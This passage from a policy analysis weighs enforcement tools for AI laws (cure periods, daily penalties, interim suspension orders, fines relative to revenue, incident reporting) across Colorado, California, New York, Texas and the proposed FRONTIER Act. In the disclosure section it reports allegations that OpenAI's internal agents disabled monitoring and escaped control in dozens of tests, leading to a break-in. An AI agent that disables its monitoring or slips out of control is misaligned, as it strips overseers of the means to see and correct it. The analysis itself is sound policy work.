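Requiring firms to prove they have corrected a violation adds little burden and closes an obvious loophole. Another Colorado law, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-27-206*, requires a firm that wants to avoid a lawsuit to declare under penalty of perjury that it has cured the violation and changed its policies, and to supply documents showing how. TicketNetwork's managers might have been more careful in their assurances to Connecticut if one of them had been required to swear to them. A sworn statement can show that a firm has done a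 risk assessment, but not that the assessment is good.

An expiry date on the right to cure limits the damage if firms wait for notices before complying. Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025) lists five states whose mandatory privacy-law cure periods were due to end between October 2025 and January 2026. States had included them to give businesses time to understand new requirements, which businesses need less as the requirements become familiar. The Californian data are consistent with firms complying as their cure right expires, but too much else changed at the same time to be sure. AI laws often add duties in stages, so it would be better if the right expired a few years after each duty starts rather than on one date for the whole law.

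Penalties that run from the start of the violation remove any gain from delaying compliance. They work best for clear duties, such as posting a required notice, because the firm knows when the violation began. Colorado's record-keeping rule will help the attorney general establish that date from records that may include version numbers and logs of changes. The EPA has long recovered what firms saved by complying late, which shows that the approach is practical, but researchers have not isolated its effect on compliance.

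The gain can be hard to calculate in AI cases. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The alleged violations concern how the company tested experimental models, which had no customers. A court could estimate what the company saved by not isolating and monitoring the tests properly, but it would mostly have to guess what the company earned by finishing them sooner.

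### Daily penalties, appeals and interim orders

Daily penalties give a firm a reason to correct a violation quickly, and they can add up to more than a single fine could. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency and reporting rules and would treat each day as a separate violation, so a 75-day violation could cost up to $75 million. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day.

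A firm may not know, however, that a daily penalty is accruing. If a court decides after 300 days that a safety framework was never detailed enough, a developer that had acted in good faith could owe $300 million. A fairer rule would count from the first day of the violation for clear duties, such as a reporting deadline, and from the regulator's notice for vague ones. This weakens deterrence somewhat for vague duties, so it makes sense only if the regulator sends notices promptly.

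Compliance deadlines should normally keep running during an appeal. Mine operators had to repair hazards while they contested citations, so their appeals delayed only the fines. This approach would also suit AI duties that are urgent or cheap to meet. It is harder to justify when complying would make the appeal pointless, as when a company has to publish a document that it says contains trade secrets. A court could then let the company share the document only with the regulator, in confidence, until the case ends.

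Interim orders matter most for dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would have to describe any correction that would remove the danger, but would not have to wait for the developer to try it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, adds that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

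A mistaken 45-day suspension of a model that brought in $90 million a day would cost its developer about $4 billion in revenue. But if the government feared an incident that would cause $100 billion of damage, the suspension would be worthwhile at any probability above 4 percent, and society would lose less than the developer because many customers could switch to another model. The bill also limits the harm from a mistaken order by allowing partial restrictions, for example on particular users or purposes. According to the same analysis, developers would get an expedited hearing at which the government has to prove its case.

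### How far the older evidence transfers

Most of the evidence on graduated enforcement concerns industries with hundreds or thousands of similar sites. The strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act would cover roughly five companies. A regulator can watch all five, so it doesn't need to use their past records to decide which to inspect. New York is setting up something similar. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also register with another state office by 1 January, so the state, unlike New York City's hiring regulator, will know which companies its law covers.

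News of a fine would also reach every leading developer within hours. Because these five rivals follow each other closely, fining one could affect the others at least as strongly as fining one paper mill affected other mills. But each developer can afford years of litigation, and a government may hesitate to halt a model that its own agencies use, much as the EPA hesitated to stop the sale of American cars. With so few firms, researchers will also struggle to measure whether these enforcement steps work.

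Slow penalties are less effective when developers release models quickly. Contested mine citations took about 600 days to resolve, and a developer that releases a model every 75 days would release eight in that time. A penalty that applies only to one model would arrive long after the company had moved to newer ones, so the penalty has to apply to the company. Rapid releases could also help a regulator, because a developer that needs approval or goodwill for a new model every few months has frequent reasons to cooperate.

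The standards for AI are vaguer than those in most of the older studies, where, for example, a mill either exceeds its discharge limit or does not. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it far from clear whether the Hugging Face break-in triggered the duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, each of which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Penalties cannot deter a company from breaking a rule it does not think applies, so early notices and published decisions may do more good for AI than in pollution control.

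Guidance can also weaken an obligation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that when a firm has followed their guidance, regulators often require it only to fix the failure for the future. No system can prevent every failure, so regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated ones. In practice, a duty to achieve a result becomes a duty to be diligent. That may be reasonable for a lender's software, but it is less reassuring for a model that could help someone build a weapon, where a single failure could do serious harm.

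The largest gap is financial. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, roughly eight minutes of that revenue. Much smaller fines worked on the paper mills, but complying probably cost the mills little.

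Deterrence depends on how much a company gains from a violation, not on its total revenue. Suppose a company of this size could release a new model a week earlier by skipping a required test, and the model would add 10 percent to its revenue. The extra week would bring in about $130 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company, even if the fine were certain. At this rate of revenue, the EU's cap of 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, and a 7 percent chance of such a fine would be enough to deter it. The calculation ignores the costs of running the model and the damage to the company's reputation, both of which favour compliance.

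The evidence on enforcement steps therefore applies better to AI companies than the evidence on fine amounts. Firms probably still respond to a credible next step, and a notice probably still helps those that did not know the rule. A legislature should not assume that fines as large as those that worked for mills or mines will work for companies that earn billions.

### Small deployers

Most organisations that AI laws cover are very different from Anthropic, such as a landlord with 50 flats who uses a screening program without knowing how it works. If the landlord failed to give 50 applicants the notice that Colorado requires, the maximum penalty of $20,000 per consumer would total $1 million, the same as the cap for a violation of SB 53 by a developer with billions in revenue. A court would probably impose far less, but a penalty of that size could easily bankrupt the landlord.

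Regulators should usually start by helping small deployers comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that obligations should be proportionate to the risk and leave organisations with the resources to comply. Some of Colorado's duties are already easy to meet. For example, a deployer can meet the duty to notify people in advance by posting a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form. A regulator could publish standard wording for the notice and write to firms that have not posted one.

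Other duties depend on information from the developer. Colorado deployers have to tell people which types of data a system used, but only to the extent that the developer gives them that information. If 300 landlords cannot explain their decisions because the same developer has told them nothing, the regulator should write to the developer. The attorney general's office can hardly write to every landlord with only $46,190 for the new law in its first budget year.

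A cure right for small firms makes sense if it has the usual limits. It should not cover every duty, since a company with two employees can run an app that produces abusive images. Exempting whole industries does not solve the problem either. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the law because it exempts many organisations likely to use AI systems, whatever their size.

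### Current proposals

The FRONTIER Act would combine many of these steps in federal law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want a single national framework whose duties depend on the developer's size. The bill would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though state attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that no AI bill passed by a House committee had reached the floor.

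*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes the bill but finds that the government would receive reports without the power to investigate them, issue subpoenas or demand documents. Unless later regulations required more, a report would only have to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether internal use was involved. The bill also drops an earlier draft's whistleblower protections and provides no funding. These gaps would seriously weaken a system of escalating sanctions, because each later step depends on someone first finding out what happened.

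The bill relies on private verifiers to fill part of this gap, and gives them immunity from most lawsuits. Someone injured by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may persuade more organisations to become verifiers. But a verifier that approves an inadequate correction would face little risk beyond losing its licence, and the developer that hires it would prefer a lenient verifier. The bill calls for an annual report from the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers remain independent.

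Other proposals rely more on lawsuits by victims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes strict liability for developers, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering an injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability with two alternatives: immunity for firms that accept audits and disclose information, and a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

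Unlike regulatory fines, liability grows with the harm, so it does not become trivial as companies grow. It works less well for the most severe risks, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and a lawsuit comes after the event. Liability could support graduated enforcement for ordinary harms, but it cannot replace interim orders.

Texas has chosen a much lighter approach. Ferraro and Saber expect its law to subject many companies to review but few to punishment. Besides using the cure period, a firm can defend itself by showing that it found the violation itself, for instance through user feedback, or that it substantially followed a recognised risk-management framework. The self-discovery defence gives companies some reason to look for problems, which the cure period alone does not.

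### Do early penalties discourage disclosure?

Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and they may publish less if regulators use what they publish against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI lends some support to this concern. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the company's own disclosures in the lawsuit, including one that its internal agents had disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab faces.

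California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, sooner than Texas could sue after sending a notice.

However, voluntary disclosure had gaps before California sued anyone over the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial. Still, if the figures are right, the public learned of about a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest only by investigating. The complaint adds that OpenAI, by its own account, did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. Leniency for companies that disclose incidents gives them little reason to look for ones they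 haven't noticed.

Making failure to report more expensive than reporting is better than avoiding penalties. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty needs to be $9 million. SB 53's single $1 million fine for failing to report is far too low, but the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty could reach $9 million in nine days.

A regulator can also reduce penalties for those who report incidents. In aviation, people who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* suggests that AI regulators could learn from this. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents. Leniency suits near misses because a report can still prevent the harm. Giving the same leniency to a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model would weaken the deterrent against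 doing so. The FRONTIER Act keeps incident reports confidential, but its penalty clause for these duties offers no reduction for prompt reporting.

### Do cure rights weaken safety duties?

The opposite complaint is that cure rights let companies neglect safety until they are caught. The Gazette (2026) reported that Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's law, wanted the right to cure to end after three years. PYMNTS describes the provision as contentious, although one investor called the revised bill "a massive improvement" on the earlier law. The Future of Life Institute argues more broadly that developers should have a strong incentive to make models safe before release.

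Businesses reply that they cannot comply with rules they do not yet understand, which is persuasive in Colorado because its rules are so late. If the state introduces the duties in stages, Crenshaw would like those with the greatest effect, such as human review, to come first. That order would protect people sooner than starting with the easiest paperwork, but human review is also among the duties that need the most preparation.

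The two sides disagree partly because they have different duties in mind. If a lender uses the wrong wording in a notice, it can correct the mistake with little harm done, and a warning letter would teach it as much as a fine. But a developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities puts other people at risk from the day it releases the model, and a cure period would let it keep whatever it gained by releasing early. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already reflect this difference, since neither gives developers of the most advanced models a right to cure.
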